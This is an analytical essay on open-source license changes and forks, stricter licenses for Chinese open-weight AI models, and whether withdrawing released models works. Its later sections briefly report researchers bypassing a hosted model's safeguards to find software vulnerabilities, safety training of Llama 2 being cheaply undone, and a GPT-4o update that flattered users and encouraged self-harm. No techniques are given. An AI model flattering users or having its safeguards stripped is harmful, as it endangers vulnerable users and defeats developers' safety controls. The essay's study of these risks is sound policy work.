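OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2025. CNCF's *OpenTofu* lists it as a Sandbox project, the foundation's entry level, so this is a sign of acceptance rather than maturity. The financial company Fidelity's switch to OpenTofu is better evidence. Futuriom's *Fidelity Ditches Terraform for OpenTofu* reports that Fidelity made OpenTofu its default in April 2025 and planned to move all of its roughly 2,000 affected applications. It had migrated 70% of projects over two quarters,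 and the manager in charge said the process had gone smoothly. If moving to a fork is this manageable for a big, cautious company, the original developer has less power over its existing users than it might have expected.

Nobody seems to have published a survey with a stated method that separates OpenTofu users from Terraform users. Spacelift's chief executive told Futuriom that half the deployments in the company's most relevant data used OpenTofu. But Spacelift is OpenTofu's largest contributor, and its customers are not a random sample. Around the same time, Spacelift published a survey of 413 infrastructure decision-makers without separate figures for the two tools.

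In the 2026 presentation, Foster used GitHub stars and personal copies of the code as a rough substitute for usage data. By that measure, people use both the originals and the forks, and the originals have lost some users. The loss appears larger for Terraform and Redis, whose forks began in a foundation, than for Elasticsearch. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, so this is weak evidence of how many users left. But it fits Fidelity's experience, and it gives no reason to think any fork has replaced its original.

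### Whether forks caused the returns to open source

Elastic added the AGPL to its license options in August 2024, and Redis did the same on May 1, 2025, making both programs open source again. Both companies deny that the forks forced the change.

In *Elasticsearch Is Open Source. Again!*, Elastic founder Shay Banon wrote that the company had changed the license "knowing it would result in a fork". He said the decision had been painful but "it worked". By his account, Amazon had invested in its own product under a different name, most of the confusion had disappeared, and Elastic felt safe enough to return to open source.

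Companies rarely describe a reversal as a defeat, so this account deserves some suspicion, but it predates the 2024 reversal. In its 2021 license update, Elastic said it would have preferred to collaborate with Amazon but was glad that the fork and its new name would end the confusion. Elastic also waited more than three years before adding the AGPL, longer than I would expect if the fork had forced the change. This evidence doesn't rule out competitive pressure, but the fork seems to have helped mostly by removing Elastic's reason for the restriction.

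Redis's explanation is less convincing. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, chief executive Trollope (2025) wrote that the 2024 license change "achieved our goal" because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork. But the original announcement had described cloud providers signing agreements with Redis and getting access to its new features. Nothing in it suggested that the company wanted two of its largest potential licensees to build a free competitor. Trollope also admitted that the change had hurt Redis's relationship with its community.

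That damage probably influenced the return to an open license, but other pressures already existed. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, rejoined the company in November 2024 and argued for the AGPL. He found that colleagues had been discussing it for a long time and that many already preferred it to the SSPL, which the wider community had not accepted as an open license. LWN's *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license (Redis blog)* credits Sanfilippo with leading the change. Valkey may well have strengthened the case for the AGPL, but establishing how much would require access to the company's internal discussions from before and after the fork.

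The other two cases make it harder to argue that forks cause companies to abandon restrictive licenses. OpenTofu has attracted contributors and large users, yet HashiCorp, which IBM bought in 2025, appears to have kept Terraform under the Business Source License. Arcee AI reversed a license change without mentioning a rival fork.

Arcee makes Mergekit, a tool for combining AI models. It had adopted the Business Source License to stop large competitors from hosting or selling the tool without dealing with the company. On October 31, 2025, it returned Mergekit to the LGPL, a copyleft license that lets companies use a library in proprietary products if they share their changes to the library. Atkins (2025), in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, explained that under the earlier license even permitted users had to ask their lawyers, startups hesitated, and contributors worried about what would happen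 to their work. Arcee also wanted the tool's terms to fit better with those of its models, which it was releasing under Apache 2.0.

So a fork is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to change its mind. Mergekit also shows that a restrictive license can drive away users it was never meant to restrict. A large competitor has lawyers who can work out what the license allows, while a three-person startup may choose another tool.

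Elastic and Redis left permissive licenses and later offered a copyleft one, the AGPL, so their forks, OpenSearch and Valkey, now have more permissive terms than the originals. The change doesn't seem to have brought many developers back to Redis. In April 2026, nearly a year after the AGPL became available, RedMonk found that Redis employees still dominated the project, with few outside contributors. Once people have set up a new project and their employers depend on it, a better license for the old one gives them little reason to move again.

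### What the successful forks had in common

All three forks had companies behind them that stood to lose money. Amazon had search customers to keep, Spacelift and its peers had products that worked with Terraform, and several cloud providers sold services based on Redis. These companies didn't need to profit from the fork itself, because paying engineers to maintain it was worthwhile if it protected their existing business. Such backing is probably the most important condition, since the manifesto for Terraform had over 1,000 individual supporters but 31 people, most of them employees of a few firms, did the regular work.

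The forks also had people who could maintain complicated software. Valkey was in the best position because its founders had already been running much of Redis. AWS had operated Elasticsearch for years and had a few people who had worked on its code. OpenTofu's developers had to learn Terraform's code as outsiders, but they started with the full source and a working program. Experience with the original project made forking faster and safer, but it wasn't essential.

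The third condition was a neutral foundation, although OpenSearch managed without one for more than three years. A foundation matters most when several competitors want to share the work. Google has little reason to improve a database that Amazon owns and could relicense later. If the Linux Foundation holds the project, both companies can contribute with less fear that the other will take control. Foster found that the two forks that started in a foundation had more varied contributors than OpenSearch, and argues that users may see such forks as safer because they are unlikely to change license again.

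Placing a project in a foundation is not enough to protect its users if one company still employs all the maintainers. Foster and Germonprez give the example of Linkerd, a networking tool that belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. All of its maintainers worked for Buoyant, which in 2024 restricted the ready-to-use stable releases to its own customers. The source code stayed open, but Linkerd had no maintainers at other companies to keep publishing those releases for everyone else.

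## The view that developers can tighten later versions and keep their users

Most companies that tighten a software license never face a lasting fork. People who think tightening works argue that a company usually waits until many people depend on its product, and that most of them will then put up with the new terms.

Foster quotes a version of this argument by the researcher Dirk Riehle, who wrote in 2023 that companies leave open source when they "need the goodwill of open source less urgently than before". By then the product has customers, and the investors who paid for its growth want a return. RedMonk's *OSS* describes many companies that used a permissive license to spread their software widely, then a stricter one to keep more of the revenue.

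Several AI developers have now left a published model under its old license and put stricter terms on the next one, which avoids the legal problems of revocation. It is less clear whether they also keep their users, because earlier cases in software provide less evidence than they seem to, and the stricter AI licenses are only months old.

### How often a license change leads to a fork

Besides OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, Foster found only two lasting forks among the 18 or so relicensed projects. One is OpenSearch Dashboards, Amazon's fork of Kibana, Elastic's tool for displaying data. The Linux Foundation hosts the other, OpenBao, a fork of HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. Both resulted from the same license changes as the three more famous forks, so all five stem from decisions by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis.

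If the five original projects are all among Foster's 18, more than a quarter of them had a lasting fork by late 2024. That is a minority, but it is large enough that a fork is not a remote risk for a company planning a license change. The risk is probably much lower if no business needs the project enough to pay for a fork.

In an older case, XFree86, which provided the graphical display on many Linux computers, adopted a license in 2004 that was incompatible with the GPL. Companies and developers backed a fork called X.org, and the original project died. Foster mentions X.org as one of the first forks caused by a license change, perhaps the first.

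Counting forks also misses dissatisfied users who move to a competing product, which is far less work than maintaining a database. A low fork rate therefore supports only part of the claim that developers keep their users.

### MongoDB changed its license without a major fork

MongoDB is the best example for this view because its database was popular and the new license was severe. In October 2018 it replaced the AGPL with the SSPL. RedMonk considers the SSPL's publication requirements for hosting companies nearly impossible to meet. MongoDB sought the Open Source Initiative's approval for the SSPL but eventually gave up. No fork comparable to Valkey or OpenSearch followed.

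The old license probably had a lot to do with this. A fork of MongoDB would have had to stay under the AGPL, and RedMonk notes that large internet companies forbade their staff to use AGPL software. So the firms with the most money to maintain a fork were not running MongoDB's code. Amazon had a search business to protect when Elastic changed its terms, but it had no comparable business built on MongoDB's code.

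Amazon did compete with MongoDB in another way, by launching DocumentDB in January 2019. DocumentDB accepts the same commands as MongoDB but doesn't use its code. Some people cited the launch as proof that MongoDB had needed the SSPL. RedMonk replies that Amazon couldn't have written and tested a new database in the few months since the license change, so it must have started while MongoDB was still under the AGPL. The SSPL therefore didn't prompt Amazon to build DocumentDB, and it didn't stop the launch either.

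MongoDB is an imperfect precedent for AI models in both respects. Hosting companies already run models released under MIT and similar licenses, so those models are closer to Redis than to MongoDB. Customers can also replace a model more easily than a database. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, for example, gives instructions for serving the model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, which many other models also support. A host that dislikes the terms can often offer another model through the same interface without forking anything.

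### What happened to the companies' finances

If tightening a license protects a company from competitors, its financial results might improve. RedMonk looked for this effect in 2024, but it could study only companies that had both changed a license and published accounts. It found four:

- MongoDB went public in October 2017 and changed its license a year later.
- Elastic went public in October 2018 and changed its license in January 2021.
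- HashiCorp went public in December 2021 and changed its license in August 2023.
- Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, changed the license of some components in December 2018 but didn't go public until June 2021.

RedMonk compared revenue, stock market value and net income over time. Revenue rose after the license changes, but at about the same rate as before. Market value followed no common pattern, growing enormously at MongoDB and moderately at Elastic but falling at HashiCorp. None of the companies was profitable, so net income was not evidence that the changes had succeeded either.

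Foster takes these results to mean that relicensing doesn't seem to bring the financial benefits companies want, which goes a little further than the data allow. Confluent has no public figures from before its change, so only three companies are left for a before-and-after comparison, and HashiCorp had little more than a year of results afterward. The stock market also moved a lot over this period. A comparison of three companies could detect a very large, consistent effect, but not a gain or loss of a few percentage points in growth.

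A steady growth rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose Elastic's growth would have slowed as Amazon took more of its customers, and the new license prevented that. Its revenue chart would then look much as it does if the license had no effect. RedMonk acknowledges that nobody can see what would have happened without the changes. (Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB were RedMonk clients at the time.)

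The study gives some support to a modest version of the view. Tightening did not cause an obvious collapse in revenue, even at Elastic, where a well-funded fork had been running for about three years. Most paying customers seem to have stayed or been replaced by new ones. The figures don't measure how many users of the free software left.

### Stricter terms for the next model

Moonshot's Kimi models show how a developer can tighten its terms for later models without changing those of an earlier release. Kimi K2 was released in July 2025 under a lightly modified MIT license. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the modification concerned only attribution. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2".

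Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. Its license keeps a similar display rule and adds a condition for companies that run a hosted model service, which it defines as giving others access to a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially.

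K2's threshold is $20 million a month from a single product, while K3's is $20 million a year from everything the company earns. Suppose Ana's hosting business makes $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. She can keep selling access to K2 under the old license without displaying its name, but she needs Moonshot's agreement to offer K3. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would also need that agreement, even if its model service had earned nothing.

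A company that meets the test needs an agreement before using K3 or a derivative for "any commercial purpose", not just hosting. As written, a cloud provider would need one to put K3 inside a shopping assistant, but an online store of the same size that sells no model access wouldn't. Purely internal use is exempt for everyone, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". The second exemption gives hosts a reason to sign, because their customers then don't have to deal with Moonshot themselves.

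Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 and earlier recent models under MIT but gave GLM-5.3 a custom license. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the license's threshold clause, which resembles Moonshot's so closely that Z.ai probably started from it. Z.ai's threshold is $10 billion, 500 times as high as Moonshot's. A company above it "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. The license requires no payment, and it lets Z.ai decide, within reason, what the review involves.

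The terms of MiniMax M3 cover many more businesses. MiniMax permits noncommercial use for free and attaches conditions to every commercial use. A company must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax. If its products using the model bring in more than $20 million a year, the company needs written authorization first. An appendix also forbids certain uses regardless of revenue, including support for "any military purpose". M3's terms are still looser than those of its predecessor, M2.7, which required permission for all commercial use.

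Alibaba's license for the largest Qwen 3.8 model requires some companies to get a separate agreement once they and their affiliates have more than $50 million in revenue, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The requirement applies to companies that offer hosted model services or an "AI Work Assistant", a category that mainly covers coding and office products. The license gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of an AI Work Assistant. Translation tools and shopping apps are outside the definition.

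The main thresholds compare as follows.

| Model | Previous terms | Revenue threshold | Whose revenue counts | What a company above it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | K2: display the name in very large products | $20 million over 12 months | Hosted model services, including affiliates' revenue | A separate agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | M2.7: permission for all commercial use | $20 million a year | The products and services that use the model | Written authorization |
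| Largest Qwen 3.8 | No earlier open release in this class | $50 million | Hosted model services and work assistants, including affiliates' revenue | A separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2: MIT | $10 billion over 12 months | Hosted model services, including affiliates' revenue | A security review |

Only K3 and GLM-5.3 are clear cases of tightening. Qwen describes its largest 3.8 model as the first of its class to be released openly, so the custom license gave outsiders access they had never had. On August 26, however, Alibaba released an experimental model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, under terms with no revenue threshold. Huxiu reports that even small hosted services and work assistants need permission before using it commercially.

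These licenses can also be ambiguous. Brand and Lambert point out that GLM-5.3's English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define. A company owned by a large investment group might not know whether its revenue counts. As with the tool Mergekit, users may avoid a license because they can't tell whether it applies to them.

### Developers who loosened their terms

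Other developers moved the opposite way in 2026. Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta both switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models. For Meta this was a sharp break from the Llama licenses. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had released earlier Command A models for noncommercial use only. It released its new flagship, Command A+, under Apache 2.0, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (2026). NVIDIA replaced its custom license with the permissive OpenMDW.

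A model's size and strength seem to matter at least as much to how restrictive its license is as the developer's country. Brand and Lambert see a contrast between Western developers adopting open licenses and leading Chinese developers becoming more restrictive, but several Chinese releases don't fit it. Their *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (2026) notes that Tencent replaced a restrictive license with Apache 2.0 for its Hy3 model. DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro model under MIT, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, under the same license. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes a similar division between models at Alibaba.

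Developers sometimes loosen their terms as well as tighten them. According to Huxiu, Alibaba's first open Qwen model in 2023 required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission. Alibaba later released many models under Apache 2.0 to attract users, and has now restricted some of the newest ones. Z.ai's first chat model allowed only noncommercial research, its next two allowed commercial use after registration, and the company later adopted the MIT license. A developer can evidently loosen its terms to win users back, so tightening them is less risky than it would be if the decision were final.

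### Why developers chose different terms

Moonshot's motive, to make money from its license, is the easiest to establish. Training a model like K3 is very expensive, and a permissive license lets other companies sell access to it and keep all the revenue. Huxiu relays Reuters reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of some partners' revenue from K3.

A shortage of computers helps explain why Moonshot didn't keep K3 closed. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Other hosts could serve the customers it turned away. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, adds that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest. The company therefore had reasons both to let others run K3 and to charge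 them for it.

TMTPost's *免费的代价*, a Chinese analysis from September 2026, argues more broadly that a developer with a strong API business, selling access to models on its own computers, can afford to give away the weights because they bring in customers. A developer that depends on other companies to host its models has to charge them. Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its API and related platform, which would explain the MIT license on GLM-5.3-Flash.

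But Moonshot, which has one of the strictest licenses, gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API, according to the same article. One could defend the theory by arguing that Moonshot lacks the computers to expand that business, but that would make computing capacity the main explanation. The theory is still a reasonable conjecture about some companies, but not a rule that separates the two groups.

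A developer can charge more for its API without changing its model's license, as DeepSeek did. On August 13 it released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT license and announced higher API prices. Huxiu reports that the peak price of output rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). According to leaked notes of an investor meeting, founder Liang Wenfeng believed that other hosts couldn't match DeepSeek's costs. The higher price makes it easier for those hosts to charge less than DeepSeek even if their costs are higher.

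Brand and Lambert suggest that open models help the large technology companies sell something else. NVIDIA benefits when more people run models because it sells the chips, and Alibaba uses open releases to interest customers in its closed models. They admit that outsiders can rarely know a company's exact motives. The Qwen license is firmer evidence of Alibaba's motives, because one clause names the company's own assistants as examples and was presumably written to protect them from competitors.

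Alibaba restricted the largest Qwen 3.8, even though Brand and Lambert consider it weaker than other models of its size. This counts against the explanation that developers who trail the leaders loosen their terms because they need users, while the leaders can afford to charge. That explanation would fit Riehle's point about goodwill, but for Google, Meta and Cohere it is a guess.

Z.ai's restriction may have more to do with safety than money. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during training, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of cybersecurity risk. A company that delays a release loses users and publicity, so the delay is better evidence of concern than a statement alone. The $10 billion threshold fits this explanation less well, because criminals could download the model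 and run it themselves, and a host with $1 billion in revenue could sell access without any review. Z.ai may have wanted to review the few companies that would serve the most people, or to have some leverage over them.

Lawsuits can also lead to restrictions. The license for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A MiniMax manager quoted by Huxiu attributed the American exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios. MiniMax said it excluded the others mainly because of changing regulation. Organizations in those places can still apply for a license.

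Analysts at Goldman Sachs predicted that Chinese developers might start charging cloud companies to host their models, which the bank called "paid weights". Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reported the forecast on July 28, a day after Moonshot published the K3 license. The bank was right about the direction at one company, but its forecast isn't evidence of what the other developers intend.

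### Early signs of whether the new terms will hold

Hosts were still willing to offer Kimi K3. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many model services. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By September, TMTPost had counted more than ten outside services, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean. Several were running K3 on their own computers rather than reselling Moonshot's service.

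The matching prices could mean that hosts had to share revenue with Moonshot and had little room to undercut it. They could also reflect the cost of running K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Comparing prices for a similarly sized model under the MIT license would help distinguish between these explanations.

At least some hosts have signed agreements with Moonshot. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal in a stock exchange filing. DigitalOcean's chief executive confirmed an agreement to Reuters and said it included help running the model efficiently and early access to the next model. So Moonshot can offer paying partners something they couldn't get by downloading the weights. This gives it an advantage over a software company that offers only permission to use the code.

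The largest cloud companies will be a harder test. Huxiu relays an August 26 Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, none of which had confirmed any terms. TMTPost explains that a deal would be complicated because big customers buy many cloud services under one contract, often at a discount, so the parties must decide how much of the payment to attribute to K3. Moonshot would also want to check the usage figures, but the cloud provider has to protect its customers' data.

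Sources differ on how many companies the $20 million threshold affects. Interconnected calls it "comically low" and says that nearly every cloud platform reselling models exceeds it. Huxiu cites a prospectus showing that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Interconnected is probably right about the well-known American hosts, but in China the clause seems to bind mainly the big cloud platforms, including Alibaba, which also competes with Moonshot as a developer.

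Companies can now also buy a license for some MiniMax models. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* lists one license with a fixed monthly fee and another priced annually by volume, without giving rates. This goes further than a clause telling large users to send an email, but the page doesn't show how many companies have paid. Huxiu concludes that the new licenses have so far given developers a basis for negotiating but not significant revenue.

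Downloads are a poor test of the new terms because almost nobody who downloads a model has $10 billion in revenue. The GLM-5.3 model card shows 410,074 downloads in a month, so the custom license didn't drive everyone away. A better measure would be whether the largest hosts offer GLM-5.3 or stay with an MIT-licensed model such as GLM-5.2.

American hosts also take on a new legal risk by signing a contract with a Chinese developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, since downloading them might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to regulate. The Commerce Department could try to block it as a transaction with a foreign adversary, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. A cautious cloud company might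 therefore prefer a slightly weaker model under the MIT license even if Moonshot's price were acceptable.

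## The view that withdrawing a released model comes too late

A developer who discovers that a released model is dangerous can take it down, but many AI safety researchers think this comes too late, because everyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running, modifying and sharing them. A stricter license on the next model does not solve this problem either. These researchers think the decisions that matter are those a developer makes before release.

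People who hold this view are clearly right that withdrawal comes too late for copies that already exist. It is harder to say how much a withdrawal can still achieve, which probably depends on who might misuse the model and what they could use instead.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, limit how many requests a customer sends, ban users, update the safeguards and shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company loses all these powers over a downloaded copy.

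*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. If that model turned out to have a similar flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each existing copy would keep the flaw until its owner chose to replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that businesses that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws.

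Old software has the same problem, and some companies run unpatched programs for years. But most people want a fix for a bug that lets attackers into their computers. A safety fix for a model often makes it refuse certain requests, so the people the developer is most worried about have a good reason to keep the old version.

People who have downloaded a model can also strip its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. A developer's safety tests therefore apply to the original model and may be a poor guide to its derivatives, which nobody has to test before sharing. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that users repackaged these modified models an average of 2.4 times each, and that the copies remain after someone removes the original.

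### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice is a good test of this view because Microsoft withdrew it over misuse and several people kept dated records of what happened next.

Microsoft released its VibeVoice model on August 25, 2025, according to the project log in *VibeVoice* (2025). The model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. It came in two sizes, 1.5B and a larger one called both "Large" and "7B". Both could imitate a person's voice from a recorded sample, and both came under the MIT License. The model card described VibeVoice as a research tool and ruled out impersonating people without their recorded consent.

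Less than two weeks later, Microsoft removed the larger model and the code for generating speech. In a notice dated September 5, the company said it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft didn't describe those instances, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

Microsoft later changed the wording of this notice. In an earlier version, kept in ivanrdg's copy of the project, *VibeVoice*, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition, since it had no control over the copies people had already made. In the current notice, Microsoft says only that it removed the code.

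Accounts differ by a day on when the removal happened. Volunteers continuing the project recorded that they made their backup on September 4, after Microsoft had removed the original (vibevoice-community, 2025). According to their log, Microsoft's repository came back the next day without the code. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, another collection of copies, dates Microsoft's removal to September 5, one day after a user called aoi-ot uploaded the larger model.

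The volunteers' order of events is almost certainly right. In *VibeVoice*, a Hacker News thread started by lastdong, someone asked why the code and the large model had disappeared. That comment was already a day old in a copy of the page saved by September 5, so Microsoft had taken the material down by September 4. Volunteers backed up the code on September 4, and Microsoft's repository reappeared on September 5 with the notice. AEmotion Studio probably mistook the date of the notice for the date of the removal. It is uncertain whether aoi-ot uploaded the weights a few hours before or after the removal, but either way, the larger model was never hard to get for more than about a day.

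| Part of the release | What Microsoft did | Where people could get it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for generating speech | Removed it by September 4, 2025 | The volunteers' continuation |
| Larger model | Removed it by September 4, 2025 | Several copies on Hugging Face |
| 1.5B model | Kept it available | Microsoft's own page |

The volunteers' log records that Microsoft removed its "models", which suggests that the 1.5B model was removed too. If so, it wasn't gone for long. In August 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still had weight files dating from the original release. Microsoft's documentation, copied in *VibeVoice-TTS*, links to the 1.5B model and marks the larger one "Disabled".

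Withdrawing the larger model but not the smaller one was odd, because the smaller one can also clone voices. AEmotion Studio describes the larger model as only marginally better in rhythm and consistency. Microsoft may have expected that few people could use the smaller model without the code, but that obstacle would have lasted only until the volunteers published their backup.

### What happened to the copies

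People found the copies quickly. A saved version of aoi-ot's profile page from about a week after the removal shows 18,200 downloads of the larger model and 278 of the 1.5B model, which the same user had also copied. The larger model was probably more attractive anyway, but a gap this wide suggests that many people used the copy because Microsoft no longer offered the file.

Microsoft's involvement with the larger model ended when it withdrew the model, but other people have since made it easier to use. The volunteers added tools for training it on new voices and languages. Someone else compressed it so that it needs less memory. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts it to a standard library for running models and includes instructions for voice cloning. That version was online in August 2026.

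The MIT License made it easy to republish the model. The person who uploaded another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, wrote that the license permits redistribution and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a copyright complaint. Copies were still up a year after the withdrawal, so Microsoft either didn't try to have them all removed or failed. Nothing suggests that it tried to revoke the license.

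Later download counts are the best evidence that the withdrawal nevertheless reduced use. In July 2026, the page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection listed 35,100 downloads for the 1.5B model. cstr's compressed copy of the withdrawn larger model, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, had 1,890 downloads in a month earlier that year, and one of the full-size copies, also called *VibeVoice*, had three. If these figures are typical, far more people downloaded the model that Microsoft still offered than the one it had withdrawn.

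That comparison is weak, though. The larger model needs a more powerful computer, which would have limited its audience in any case, and its downloads are spread over an unknown number of copies. The number of downloads also isn't the number of people, since an automated system can fetch the same file many times. Nobody seems to have published a proper measurement, which would need the larger model's downloads from Microsoft's page before September 4 and the total from all known copies afterward.

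### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Microsoft had a similar experience in April 2024 with a language model called WizardLM-2. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers published the model and deleted it a few hours later. The Information had reported that they deleted it because they "accidentally missed" a toxicity test that the company required before release.

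Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it, and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. Microsoft withdrew the model within hours, compared with days for VibeVoice, but acting sooner made little difference. A developer would probably have to notice its mistake before anyone finished downloading the files, which is unrealistic for a model that people are waiting for.

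However, WizardLM-2 had missed a test rather than failed one, and it may have been no more toxic than other models available at the time. If so, the copies did little harm. Although the case is good evidence of how fast a model spreads, it shows little about what happens when a dangerous model spreads.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face in August 2024, after people had been using and modifying it for nearly two years. Nobody rushed to save copies because the model and its derivatives were already widely available elsewhere. Runway gave little public explanation, so it is unclear whether safety had anything to do with the decision. The most visible effect was on ordinary users whose programs fetched the model from Runway's page. Those programs stopped working until users pointed them to a copy. The withdrawal would not have affected someone who had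 already saved the model to generate harmful images.

### How Anthropic suspended Fable 5

In June 2026, a hosted model was withdrawn, repaired and returned to service in under three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. It had also given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes an official confirming that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

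The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

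If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people in dozens of countries would have had copies by June 12, and the order could have stopped only Anthropic's own service. The company could still have trained the new classifier, but anyone running their own copy of the model could have left it out.

The suspension also shows why some people prefer models that nobody can switch off. Hundreds of millions of people could lose access because of an order whose basis Anthropic disputed. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the shutdown caused major disruption for very little added safety. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent legal process with clear technical grounds.

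Six weeks later, 25 companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among them and that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not sign. Constantin argues that Anthropic had made the letter's case on its own behalf when it objected to the June order. But Anthropic objected to how the government used its power over a hosted model, and a company can consistently object to that use while still wanting such a power to exist.

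A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals its weights. It would then be in much the same position as a developer that had published them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it warns that current security may not stop the most capable attackers.

### What withdrawal can still achieve

The main reply to the safety researchers is that withdrawing a model can be worthwhile even if some copies remain. Most people get a model from its official page. When that page disappears, they have to know that copies exist, find one and decide whether to trust a file from a stranger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts this point, calling removal from the major sites "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users".

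The VibeVoice case gives this some support. In the Hacker News thread, one person already knew that copies were circulating, while another had to ask for a link to the code and weights. This small obstacle might stop someone who wanted to clone a colleague's voice as a joke, but a telephone fraud gang would get past it in minutes.

How much withdrawal helps therefore depends on the kind of harm. The harm from fake recordings of classmates or coworkers depends mostly on how many people make them, so discouraging even half of those people would do a lot of good. Withdrawal helps least with dangers like a major cyberattack, which worry safety researchers most, because one determined group with a copy of the model could be enough to carry one out.

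Withdrawing a model also signals that the developer no longer endorses it. A company with a legal department may avoid a speech model that Microsoft removed over misuse, even if the license still permits its use. This effect is plausible, but it mainly influences careful organizations, which were unlikely to misuse the model anyway. The person in the thread who asked why the model was gone thought that pulling it after copies had spread was mostly bad publicity. That seems too harsh when a company has learned of actual misuse. Leaving the official page up would have made the model easier to find and suggested that Microsoft didn't mind the misuse.

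### Benefits of open weights and marginal risk

Many users benefit from the fact that a released model can't be effectively withdrawn. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and it doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model or shut it down. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes developers adapting open-weight models to minority languages and outside researchers finding flaws that the original developer missed. Toh and Jain, who want to keep the most powerful models closed, acknowledge most of these benefits and add that open weights reduce dependence on a few large providers.

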